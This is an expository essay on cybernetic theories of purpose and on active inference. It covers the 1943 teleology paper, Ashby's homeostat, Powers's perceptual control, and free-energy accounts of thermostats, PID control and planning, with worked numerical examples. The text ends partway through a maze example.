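# Active inference and the free energy principle as an account of purpose

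## Purpose as behaviour corrected by feedback

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took shape in the 1940s around a mechanical definition of purpose. Under this definition, a thing behaves purposefully when the gap between its present state and a goal state drives behaviour that shrinks the gap. Active inference, the proposed successor from neuroscience, restates this idea in terms of probability and prediction. An old question about the cybernetic definition also applies to active inference, namely whether a thing can have a purpose if nothing inside it represents a future and searches for a way to reach it.

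In this debate, a purpose is an outcome that behaviour aims at, rather than one it merely ends in. In negative feedback, a device senses its error, meaning how far it is from a goal state, and corrects in the opposite direction. A thermostat does this, and the temperature on its dial is the set point, the value at which the error is zero and the correction stops. Internal search is more demanding, because the system must generate candidate actions or plans internally and compare them before acting, as a chess program does with the many moves it considers but never plays. A thermostat has feedback and a set point but no search, so if it has a purpose, purpose does not require search. The founders of cybernetics accepted roughly this view.

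### The classification of 1943

The definition goes back to a seven-page essay by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to the wartime attempt by the mathematician, Norbert Wiener, and the engineer, Julian Bigelow, to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but it led to a way of thinking about purpose as closing a gap, in that case between the target and the exploding shell.

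*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) begins by limiting the study of an object to its output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and its input (any outside event that changes it), leaving out its internal structure. Under this rule, whether an object searches internally cannot count for or against its having a purpose.

They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. They admitted that this was far too broad to be useful by itself, and narrowed it step by step.

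The first distinction is between active and passive behaviour, based on the source of the energy. An active object is the source of the energy in its output, even if it took in that energy earlier. A thrown object is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A bird in soaring flight is also passive because it steers using energy that stays outside it.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. They used this definition to reject the view that all machines have purposes. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock runs in an orderly way and serves its owner's purpose, but it moves toward no particular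 final condition. A gun can be fired at a target or at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to its performance. They did, however, call servomechanisms, such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, intrinsically purposeful.

The essay uses "feedback" in the negative sense, where signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. In positive feedback, as in an amplifier, some of the output returns as input with the same sign and adds to the signal instead of correcting it. Some purposeful behaviour uses no signals from the goal once it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog, or a frog at a fly, too fast for an impulse to travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change the movement. An engineer can likewise set a machine to run into a lamp even if the machine cannot detect light.

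Continuous feedback does better than this when the goal moves, but it can overcorrect. A machine following a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal from the other side, and swing wider each time until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand oscillates more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in voluntary movement. They reached this hypothesis from the behaviour of a badly damped machine, which is probably the essay's best argument for treating organisms and machines alike.

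The last division is between behaviour that involves prediction and behaviour that does not. An amoeba follows a source without extrapolating its path. A cat chasing a mouse heads for where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow requires a still higher order. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow guessed that other mammals are limited to low orders of prediction and that humans can reach much higher ones.

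Even the top level of this scheme involves no internal search. The cat extrapolates a path to one future position and runs there, and it need not compare several routes. The scheme therefore requires at most a representation of the future, and under its own rule of method it can require only behaviour that looks as if there were one.

### Two tensions in the text

The word "interpreted" conflicts with the word "intrinsically". If purpose depends on how an observer may interpret behaviour, it isn't intrinsic to the torpedo. For it to be intrinsic, something about the torpedo must make the interpretation right or wrong. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the vagueness, but argued that we know purpose from our own voluntary acts, where it is a physiological fact. When someone lifts a glass of water, they select the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow without being selected. This may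 be true, but it is a claim about what happens inside a person, which the essay had excluded on its opening page. They then conceded that the definition is "operationally largely meaningless", but kept it because it is useful.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" eventually restricts teleological behaviour to behaviour controlled by error, the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". Feedback makes this definition more precise than the paper's earlier one, but an interpreter must still decide which state counts as final.

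The other tension concerns feedback. The scheme has a branch for purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet according to the same page all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it. A charitable reading is that the requirement is for signals from the goal "at some time", whereas the branch concerns signals during the movement. This reading covers the frog, which sees the fly before it strikes, and the snake. It does not cover the machine that runs into a lamp it cannot detect, because no signal from the lamp ever reached the machine. Whoever aimed the machine saw the lamp, so the machine either gets its purpose from that person or has none, and it is hard to see how it differs from the gun, which the scheme does not class as purposeful.

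### Ashby's essential variables and Powers's perceptions

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, defined the final state in terms of survival. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) observed that an animal's physiological variables differ widely in how much they matter. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. Ashby called the variables that are closely tied to survival and to one another the essential variables. An animal survives as long as these stay within given limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. A kitten new to fires may walk into one or sit too far away to keep warm. An experienced cat adjusts its distance as the fire rises and sinks, which keeps its skin temperature within limits.

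This gives purpose a content that the 1943 definition lacked, by defining the goal as a region in which certain variables have to stay. An experimenter can identify these variables by disturbing each one and seeing whether the animal recovers or changes into "something very different from what it was originally".

Correction by feedback doesn't yet explain how an animal comes by behaviour that works. Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show how that could happen without foresight. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and each sends the other three a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre. The polarity and strength of these currents determine whether they bring the magnets back to the centre or drive them away from it. A stepping switch in each unit holds 25 settings of these values, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers, so the four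 switches offer 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch steps to a new setting. It keeps stepping until the magnet returns.

In one trial with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the magnet moved away from the centre. The switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed in a row before one worked. He compared this with an automatic pilot whose ailerons are connected backwards. An ordinary automatic pilot would keep making every roll worse, while a homeostat would do so only until the deviation forced a change of setting.

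Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes the principle as a random search for a configuration that achieves a goal. This is not internal search in the sense above, because the homeostat compares nothing before it acts. It tries each configuration physically and drops it after it fails. A failed trial does little harm when the machine is only moving magnets in water troughs, but it could do much more in an aeroplane.

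Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, later proved that the simplest of the regulators that make outcomes as uniform as possible is a "model" of the system it regulates. "Model" here means that the regulator's actions are a mapping of the system's states, and a table pairing each state with one action would qualify. They also ranked correction by error rather low, because it must wait for some error and so can only partly succeed. A cow has a centre in its brain that raises heat production when its blood cools, but if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has sensed the cold and the body has responded. If that is right, negative feedback is one means to a goal, and often the backup, so equating purpose with it, as the restricted definition of 1943 does, looks like a mistake.

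William T. Powers, an American control engineer, kept the feedback and changed the account of what it controls. *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality* gives the claim of his 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*: living organisms behave in order to control what they perceive. A little algebra shows what he had in mind. Let p be the value a system senses, r its set point, o the effect of the system's own output on p, and d the effect of everything else, the disturbance. Then p = o + d. Suppose the output is proportional to the error, so that o = k(r − p), where k is the gain. Solving for the settled state gives

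p = (kr + d) / (1 + k) and o = k(r − d) / (1 + k).

As k grows, p stays close to r whatever the disturbance does, and o comes close to r − d. With a gain of 99, a disturbance of ten units shifts p by a tenth of a unit. The output changes by nearly as much as the disturbance, in the opposite direction, so the sensed value hardly changes. An observer who records only disturbances and outputs will see what looks like a stimulus and a response. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of a sugary meal, which disturbs a variable that the body is already holding steady rather than acting as a stimulus that causes the body to lower its glucose.

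The loop also holds only the sensed value steady. If a candle is lit under a thermostat, the room goes cold while the sensor stays at its set point.

Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, applied the argument to an experiment in which rats had to press a lever a certain number of times within an interval to avoid a shock. A conventional analysis writes the response R as a function of the stimulus S. But pressing the lever changes what the rat receives, so the effective input depends on both R and S, and the equation has to be R = g(h(R, S)), where g describes the rat and h describes the apparatus. The model he fitted to one rat predicted the pressing rate of another, in an altered version of the experiment, with a typical error of less than one press a minute. This is a proper prediction, though it comes from very few rats. Powers concluded that experiments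 of this type reveal more about the apparatus than about the animal.

Powers explained what sets r by proposing a hierarchy of six orders of control systems, from spinal reflexes up to a person's concepts of whole systems. Each level acts by specifying the set points of the level below. An organising system, above or beside this learned hierarchy, changes its arrangement whenever what he called the organism's intrinsic state departs from its own set points. These intrinsic set points are not learned, and Powers described satisfying them, "whatever they may be", as the final determinant of action. The regress therefore ends with them, though the theory includes little detail about them.

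Powers's hierarchy makes it harder to infer purposes from behaviour. Suppose two higher systems send contradictory set points to a lower system that they share. The lower system then settles at a compromise, a "virtual reference-level", and resists disturbance from it like any other control system. An observer who saw the organism actively defend this value would naturally call it the goal, but neither higher system has that goal. On Powers's theory, the person may be stuck at the compromise, with both aims unsatisfied.

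### The objections of Taylor and Scheffler

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to the 1943 definition well before Powers wrote, arguing in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) that it is both vague and too broad. If behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a static object exhibits behaviour whenever other things move around it. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the 1943 essay uses once and never defines. Taylor noted that, in the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they have some mutual relationship.

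The objection about static objects is weak on its own. A rock among moving things may "behave", but it supplies no energy, so the scheme excludes it at the next step. The objection about correlation is more serious, because almost any active thing ends up in some definite relation to something else. A spring clock that runs down reaches a final condition, stopping at a definite time and a definite distance from the wall. The essay denies that a clock moves toward a final condition, which is understandable, but its definition doesn't explain why this one doesn't count. Taylor also held that we cannot identify the goal of an inanimate thing's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. On this view, the torpedo seems to be after the ship because we know what torpedoes are for.

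*Philosophy of Science* published Taylor's paper in October 1950, along with a reply and his rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that there was little in their essay to which Taylor did not "emphatically object", and that he objected even to the statement that a system may reach a final condition. They defended a distinction between the vague and the general, and argued that Taylor weakened his criticism by offering no conception of purpose of his own. Taylor granted the omission but denied that it weakened his criticism. He seems right about that, since one can show that a definition is too broad without having a better one. He then gave an account of purpose in terms of desire and belief. This led to a lasting disagreement, because desires and beliefs are states of the agent, and the 1943 method was to define purpose without referring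 to such states.

Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) raised two further problems: behaviour can be aimed at a goal that does not exist, and it can be difficult to tell one goal from another.

The 1943 definition treats a goal as a relation to another object or event, and feedback as signals from it. A cat waiting at an empty mouse-hole has no mouse to relate to or receive signals from. Ashby reprints a case that raises the same problem, although he used it to make a different point. The naturalist Lloyd Morgan gave his ducklings a tin of water each morning. On the sixth morning he left the tin dry, and they scooped, dipped their heads and went through the motions of washing for about ten minutes. They gave up sooner the next day, and on the third dry day they walked up to the tin and left. Ashby was interested in the third day, which showed that feedback had changed their behaviour.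 The first ten minutes are a problem for the definition of purpose because the ducklings were plainly trying to bathe, but the feedback loop contained no water.

A torpedo that strikes a ship has also reached its propellers, its cargo and the source of a certain noise. Each of these is a final condition with a definite correlation to some object, so the strike alone doesn't show which one was the goal. Feedback helps here more than the critics might allow, because an experimenter can tow a noise-maker behind the ship and see whether the torpedo follows the noise or the ship. But if two candidates always occur together, the behaviour fits both equally well, and the observer has to choose between them or examine the torpedo's mechanism.

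### Three tests for a successor

These disputes leave three demands that any later theory of purpose has to meet.

*Absent goals.* The theory must use something present to explain behaviour directed at something absent or still in the future. Set points largely meet this requirement. A thermostat's setting exists now, whatever the temperature of the room, and Powers's cat would be acting on a present discrepancy between what it perceives and a standard for what it should perceive. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* similarly argues that when we find our mislaid car keys, past experience guides us, not a future event. But this answer places the goal inside the system as a stored standard, so it is available only to a theory that considers the system's internal workings. A stored standard for one variable is also much less than a representation of a future and a route to it.

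An account of purpose must explain why a system has one goal rather than another that fits its behaviour equally well. The torpedo's builders gave it its target, and Ashby set the homeostat's relay to close at 45 degrees. For animals, Ashby pointed to the species and, behind that, to natural selection, while Powers pointed to an intrinsic state whose contents he did not specify. A later theory whose equations include a goal chosen by the modeller describes a purposeful system without explaining where its purpose comes from.

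Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. The woodpecker clearly has a goal and the pendulum doesn't, and a theory of purpose should explain why. The 1943 scheme excludes the pendulum because all the energy of its swing comes from the push, but this criterion also excludes a soaring hawk that is looking for a meal. Ashby equated adaptive behaviour with stability, which excludes fewer systems. He considered only systems with plenty of free energy, but among the forerunners of his view he quoted a passage from Ivan Pavlov in which the balance of inner and outer forces keeps a stone in existence just as it keeps an animal. A river also gets round every obstacle on its way to the sea, but nobody calls the sea its goal. A theory that cannot exclude such cases might still treat them all as as-if agents, things whose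 behaviour matches what a rational agent would do, whatever is inside them. It would then need another reason to say that the woodpecker is after grubs and the river is not after anything.

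## Action as the reduction of prediction error

Active inference keeps the thermostat's set point but treats it as a probability model's prediction. If the model predicts a reading of 21 degrees, a reading of 17 is improbable, and the heater comes on because a warmer room makes the readings more probable. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is the theory's main architect. He and his collaborators want to explain both perception and action with one quantity, variational free energy, without a separate scale of reward or value.

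### Surprisal and free energy

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce observations. For a thermostat, the hidden state s is the room's true temperature and the observation o is the sensor's reading. The model combines a prior p(s), the probability of each temperature before any reading, with a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of each reading at a given temperature. Together these determine p(o), the overall probability of each reading.

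The surprisal of an observation is −ln p(o), so improbable observations have high surprisal. It is not the feeling of surprise, and its value depends on whose model we use to calculate p(o). *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) gives the example of a fish, for which being out of water is a high-surprisal state. The same state has low surprisal under a bird's model because birds are ordinarily out of water.

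To compute p(o), a system would have to add up the probability of the observation over every possible hidden state, which is rarely feasible outside toy examples. Variational free energy avoids that sum. Let q(s) be the system's current belief, where "belief" means only a probability distribution over hidden states. Free energy F is the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s), and the system can evaluate both of these terms. Because p(o, s) = p(s|o) p(o), the average splits into two parts:

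F = D_KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the current belief with p(s|o), the belief that Bayes's theorem yields given the reading. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so F is never smaller than surprisal.

Changing a belief alters only q, so it can reduce the divergence, at best to zero, but can't change the surprisal. Action can lower the surprisal by changing o to a more probable observation. The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg's *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'* gives the example of a cold lizard. Better perception makes the lizard more certain that it is too cold, but it has to move to a sunny rock to get warm.

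### A worked thermostat

Suppose the prior is a normal distribution centred on 21 degrees and the sensor reads 17. Each prediction error counts in proportion to its precision, the inverse of a variance. If m is the centre of the belief, π_o the precision of the sensor and π_p the precision of the prior, the part of F that depends on the errors is

½[π_o(17 − m)² + π_p(m − 21)²].

If both precisions are 1, a belief of 17 matches the sensor exactly but is four degrees from the prior, which gives a score of 8. A belief of 21 also scores 8. The best belief is 19, which scores 4. Apart from a constant, that 4 is the surprisal of the reading, so the system can only reduce it by warming the room. If the heater brings the reading up to 19, the best belief moves to 20 and the score falls to 1, and at a reading of 21 the score is zero.

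The push on the heater comes from the gap between the belief and the reading, multiplied by the sensor's precision. With the sensor's precision still at 1, changing the precision of the prior gives these results:

| Precision of the prior | Belief (degrees) | Gap driving the heater | Quadratic part of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 20.96 | 3.96 | 7.92 |

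If the prior is weak, the evidence revises it and leaves almost no error to drive action. The more precise the prior, the less the evidence changes it and the more of the discrepancy the heater has to remove. This account therefore treats a set point as a prior too precise for evidence to revise. As the prior's precision grows, the remaining error approaches four degrees, which is the error signal of an ordinary thermostat.

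However, high precision alone is not quite enough to keep the prior fixed. In ordinary Bayesian learning, each belief becomes the prior for the next observation. After a hundred readings of 17, a prior at 21 with a precision of 100 would have fallen to 19, and the thermostat's goal would have fallen with it. The example works only because it restores the prior to 21 before every reading. Something has to exempt the goal from learning, and the formula for F does not.

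### Reflexes in place of commands

An arm has many muscles, so something has to turn a prediction into the right contractions. In the conventional account, the brain computes motor commands and keeps a copy of them, called the efference copy, to help it predict the sensations its movements cause. Perrinet, Adams and Friston (2016), in *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays*, replace the commands with predictions. The brain sends the spinal cord a prediction of what the body will sense during the movement, and reflex arcs, the fast local loops between sensors and muscles, contract the muscles until the sensation matches the prediction. This scheme needs no efference copy, and it represents a desired movement as a prior belief about how hidden states will move.

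Perrinet and colleagues applied active inference to eyes tracking a moving target, where delays make simple error correction unreliable. A retinal image takes about 50 milliseconds to reach the brain areas that detect motion, and a signal takes another 40 or so to reach the eye muscles. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second covers a metre during the first delay alone. Their simulated system represents speed and acceleration as well as position, so it can extrapolate the target's motion over these delays. Its generative model also includes a belief that the target and the centre of gaze are both drawn towards one hidden moving point. This point need not exist, but the eye movements fulfil the part of the belief that concerns the gaze.

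The simulations reproduce some classic findings about pursuit, including anticipatory movements. They show that predictions plus reflexes can produce this behavior, but not that the visual system works this way. Perrinet and colleagues describe their work as complementing existing engineering-style models, which already account for much of the data.

The reflex account also has to explain why the brain doesn't notice that the arm is still and drop its prediction. The usual answer, given by the neuroscientist Anil Seth in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), is that the brain briefly lowers the precision of errors about the body's position. This fits evidence that people's sensations are weaker during their own movements. Sensory precision has to be low compared with the prior's, but the thermostat example shows that it must still be high enough to drive action. With the prior's precision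 at 1 and the sensor's at 0.01, the belief is again 20.96, but the push on the heater is the gap of 3.96 multiplied by 0.01, or only about 0.04.

### The link to PID control

Proportional–integral–derivative control, or PID control, is the standard feedback method in engineering. Baltieri and Buckley report that more than 90 per cent of industrial controllers use it or its simpler form, PI control, which omits the derivative. If e is the error, the set point minus the reading, the controller's output is

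u = k_p e + k_i ∫e dt + k_d de/dt.

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term accumulates past error, so it can cancel a steady disturbance such as an open window, and the derivative term damps oscillation. The three constants k are the gains, and choosing them well is the difficult part.

Baltieri and Buckley derived the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller from free energy minimisation. They gave the system a linear generative model in which the controlled variable quickly settles at the target on its own. When this assumed settling is fast enough, and the model's dynamics have higher precision than the senses, the belief stays at the target whatever the sensor reads. Action then depends on the difference between target and reading, and on the corresponding differences in velocity and acceleration. The precision on the reading becomes the integral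 gain, the precision on its rate of change becomes the proportional gain, and the precision on its acceleration becomes the derivative gain.

They tested the PI version on a simulated car, with a prior of 10 kilometres per hour and zero acceleration. Wind, which the model did not include, pushed the car away from that speed, and the controller brought it back after a short transition. When the precisions could also adapt to reduce free energy, the car countered disturbances faster, but its speed varied more and it became more sensitive to sensor noise. This gives engineers a principled way to think about tuning, but it does not remove the trade-off.

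*Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) similarly obtains a PI controller as a limiting case. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review, mentions thermostats and motors as simple systems that PID suits. The review adds that the derivation usefully exposes assumptions hidden in PID and suggests how to relax them. PID assumes, for example, that an action changes a quantity, its velocity and its acceleration equally, which is not true of a real car.

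The derivation shows that active inference continues the cybernetic programme, since negative feedback is a special case of it. It doesn't show that an ordinary PID controller contains beliefs. Three gains and a subtraction produce the same behaviour, so an observer who sees only the behaviour has no reason to prefer a description that includes beliefs.

*Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) compares active inference with a standard engineering design that first estimates the state of the world and then acts on the estimate. The task was to bring a one-kilogram block to rest at a given point on a frictionless surface. The standard design did this well until an external force missing from its model made the block drift away. The active inference design, which modeled an imaginary spring pulling the block to the target, was robust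 to such forces. But Baltieri and Buckley traced this robustness to a mechanism equivalent to integral control, which the standard design they tested lacked, so the comparison is better evidence for integral control than for inference.

### Helmholtz or Ashby

Histories of these ideas usually start with Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physiologist who described perception as unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. The psychologist Richard Gregory later compared perception to testing hypotheses. On this reading, the brain resembles a scientist trying to find out what the world is like, and its actions are experiments.

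Seth starts instead from Ashby's essential variables. He adds Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators and models, and Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which a controller must be able to take at least as many states as the system it controls. He concludes that brains have models because bodies need regulation, and that perception follows from this need.

Seth thinks predictive accounts apply more naturally to the senses that monitor the inside of the body, because an unexpected blood sugar level is usually bad for an animal, whereas an unexpected sight may be harmless or even useful. When blood sugar falls, the resulting prediction errors produce hunger. The animal can then break down fat or look for food, and the relative precisions of the errors determine which it does. Seth acknowledged that the experimental evidence for predictive processing in general was only circumstantial.

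The weak step is from Ashby's theorem to a generative model. The theorem's "model" can be just a table, while a generative model assigns probabilities to hidden causes. Seth partly allows for this by granting that simple controllers can have models that are only implicit in their mechanism. He argues that explicit inference is useful when one sensation could have many causes. This is plausible, but the theorem was supposed to show that a model is necessary, not just useful.

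*A tale of two densities* makes a related case that relies less on the theorem. It treats the generative model as a control system because an organism uses the model to select actions that keep it within the bounds typical of its kind. This argument seems a safer basis for the cybernetic reading.

Seth's derivation is less convincing as history. Baltieri and Buckley write that the theory first emerged in computational, behavioural and cognitive neuroscience, and that people suggested the connection to cybernetics over time. Perrinet, Adams and Friston cite work by Gregory, Dana Ballard, Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan and others when they state that the brain maximises the evidence for its model of sensory inputs. Most of these sources are on perception, neural coding and machine learning, and Ashby is not among them. Friston does accept the connection, however. *Active interoceptive inference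 and the emotional brain*, which he wrote with Seth, links predictive processing to early cybernetic ideas about control. Seth's account is probably best read as an argument about what the theory ought to rest on.

### The crooked scientist

Bruineberg's main argument against the Helmholtzian reading uses the example of a person under a shower that is too hot. The water's heat is the most likely cause of the burning sensation, and any experiment the person performs will confirm this. If the brain's aim were to find the best explanation of its sensations, it would settle on this one, and the person would stay under the water and burn.

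A person whose shower is not comfortably warm turns the tap. In active inference terms, the brain treats "I am under a comfortably warm shower" as the hypothesis to preserve and changes the world until the evidence matches it. Bruineberg calls the brain a "crooked scientist" because it has a stake in the theory that it is alive and manipulates the data to support that theory.

An agent may still act to gather information. Someone with shampoo in their eyes might first feel for the wall to find out where they are, and then reach for the tap. Bruineberg argues that finding out serves the movement towards a better state. The thermostat's estimate is also biased towards the preferred temperature. At a prior precision of 100, it estimates the room at 20.96 degrees while its sensor reads 17, so it measures temperature very poorly but controls it well.

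Bruineberg thinks Seth's version explains the shower example but too little of human purpose. Metabolic needs don't determine how a philosopher finishes a sentence, and an academic who skips dinner to finish a paper is acting against those needs. He appeals instead to skills and social practices, but concedes that proponents of active inference had done little to explain how people learn suitably optimistic predictions.

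The shower example also raises a difficulty that Bruineberg's argument does not resolve. To turn the tap the right way, the person has to register that the water is too hot. A brain that held only the hypothesis that the water is comfortable would have no reason to turn the tap either way. So the person seems to need an accurate belief about the water and, separately, a representation of how it should be.

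### Whether a goal can be a prediction

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, but when a desire is unmet, the world should change. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue that active inference erases this distinction. They quote proponents, including Friston, who hold that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

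The objection's central example is reaching for a mug. A single state can't represent both that a person's hand is by their side and that they want it on the mug. Precision doesn't help, because giving a prediction more weight gives the evidence against it less. A prediction with enough weight to drive action therefore has too much weight to track where the hand is. But people monitor their movements and can correct a reach midway. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) repeats the objection and treats it as unresolved.

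Baltieri and Buckley's car corrects for wind even though its belief about its speed stays at the target throughout, because the deviation reaches the controller as an error. A reaching arm might do the same, so the corrections alone are not decisive. But an error signal inside a reflex loop doesn't seem enough to explain how someone can perceive where their hand is during the reach and use that information for another purpose, such as steering round a glass.

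Yon and colleagues also point to addiction, where people can feel driven to take a drug that they expect not to enjoy. This case looks weaker, because a defender of active inference can posit two predictions that need not agree, a firm one that the person will take the drug and another about how pleasant it will be. Seth suggests that addiction may involve strong predictions about the body, which people act to confirm at the expense of the body's wider needs.

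In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Colin Klein raises a more general worry about motivation. A system that only avoids prediction error could sit in a dark room where nothing unexpected happens. Klein argues that solutions based on predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable, and that the free energy principle might escape the problem only by becoming an idealised model that is literally false. Yon and colleagues cite him for the objection that predictions can't motivate unless we assume that implausibly many, or implausibly specific, predictions are innate. A person who wants a mug of coffee and a finished paper needs far more of these predictions than a thermostat, which needs only one.

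Andy Clark (2019), in *Beyond desire?*, replies that the worry is misplaced because desires emerge as webs of prior "beliefs". Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, favour the reply that the brain prioritises certain predictions over others. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, goes further and calls the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary. He defines desire as a layered inference that starts from a person's emotional state and ends in the precision given to possible courses of action.

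Another reply is formal. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* converts rewards into prior probabilities by making the probability of an outcome proportional to exp(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how sharply the agent prefers better outcomes. With β at 2, two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0 have prior probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. An agent that acts to fulfil these "beliefs" will seek the better outcome, so the mathematics of prediction can express a preference. But the 0.88 comes from the rewards, not from how often the outcome occurs, and it would be the same if the outcome almost never happened.

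*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* quotes a related objection from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who hold that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. The paper rejects their conception of desire, but the thermostat example seems to support their objection. If a room is at 17 degrees, the prediction that it is at 21 is false, but nobody would call a thermostat setting of 21 false.

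The eye-movement model probably offers the best answer to the mug example. It has separate beliefs about where the gaze is now and which point will attract it. An analogous model of reaching could represent the hand as being at the person's side and about to move to the mug, without contradiction. But the belief about movement has to persist despite evidence against it. Baltieri and Buckley's controller, for instance, would lose its goal if it learned that the block isn't attached to a spring. So the generative model still contains the distinction that Yon and colleagues defend, now between the parts that evidence can revise and the parts that action has to satisfy. Defenders can call both of them predictions, but they haven't shown that one kind of state fills both roles.

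Yon and colleagues suggested their own solution, based on models that look further into the future and hold separate predictions about states of the world and about possible actions. They observed that it is tempting to call these predictions beliefs and desires, but that no theorist had done so as of 2020. They would welcome this step, though it would mean accepting a real discontinuity between systems that have predictions about the future, such as animals, and systems that reduce error without them, such as viruses.

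## Planning for observations that have not happened

A thermostat acts on its current reading, and the sign of the error determines what it does. A rat at the junction of a maze can't choose a direction this way, because its error, the lack of food, is the same whether the food is to the left or the right. Its best first move may even be away from both arms, to a place where it can find out which one to enter. A rat that only corrected its present error would not make this detour, because the detour brings it no nearer to food.

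An active inference agent plans for observations that have not happened by computing the expected free energy, G, of possible action plans (sequences of future actions). It favours the plan with the lowest G.

### Two ways to write the score

Variational free energy, the quantity that drives the thermostat, needs an observation, and the future has not supplied one yet. So the agent predicts. For a plan π, its generative model gives Q(s|π), the probability of each hidden state if the agent carries out the plan, and Q(o|π), the probability of each observation. A separate distribution, P(o), gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, score a plan by its risk and its ambiguity. For a single future step, with preferences over observations, the score is

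G(π) = D_KL[Q(o|π) || P(o)] + E[H[P(o|s)]],

where E is the average over the agent's predictions. The divergence is the risk, which measures how far the observations that the plan would probably bring are from the preferred ones. The other term is the ambiguity. H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is, so ambiguity is high in places where even an agent that knew the hidden state could not say what it would observe. Switching on a light in a dark room lowers it.

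The same score can also take this form:

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − E[D_KL[Q(s|o,π) || Q(s|π)]].

Here −E[ln P(o)] is the surprisal the agent expects, measured against its preferences, and E[ln P(o)] is the plan's goal value. The divergence is the information gain, or how far the observation would shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. G subtracts this gain, so a plan scores better if the agent would learn something by following it.

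The two forms agree exactly if the agent predicts observations with the same likelihood it will later use to interpret them and then updates by Bayes's theorem. Risk is the expected surprisal minus the entropy of the predicted observations, and the information gain is that entropy minus the ambiguity. With approximate beliefs, the forms agree only approximately, so *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) assumes a good approximate posterior when it writes risk in terms of observations. The forms can also differ if the preferences concern hidden states, as in Da Costa and colleagues' main version. The extra term is then the divergence between the beliefs the agent expects to hold after observing and those implied by the model containing its preferences. The forms agree only when this term is close to zero.

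### A signal and two arms

This example uses invented numbers to show how the score works. One arm of a maze is rich and yields food on three steps out of four, while the other is poor and yields food on one step out of four. The rat considers each arm equally likely to be the rich one, and a signal near the junction correctly shows which one is. The rat has two steps, must end in an arm, and can't leave an arm once it enters. Its preferences assign probability 0.7 to food, 0.05 to an empty arm and 0.125 to each of the two readings of the signal.

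| One step spent at | Expected surprisal | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either arm | 1.676 | 0.131 | 0.983 | 0.562 | 1.545 |
| The signal | 2.079 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |

The arm is better on expected surprisal alone, since a blind guess brings food half the time and the signal never does. The signal has the lower G because it reveals which arm is rich, while one step in an arm gives little information about that. In the other form of G, the signal's advantage appears as lower ambiguity, because the signal is perfectly reliable and the arms are not.

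Adding the steps gives the score of each plan. The agent then turns scores into probabilities by making each plan's probability proportional to exp(−G).

| Action plan | G | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, then left | 2.93 | 0.27 |
| Signal, then right | 2.93 | 0.27 |
| Left, then stay | 3.09 | 0.23 |
| Right, then stay | 3.09 | 0.23 |

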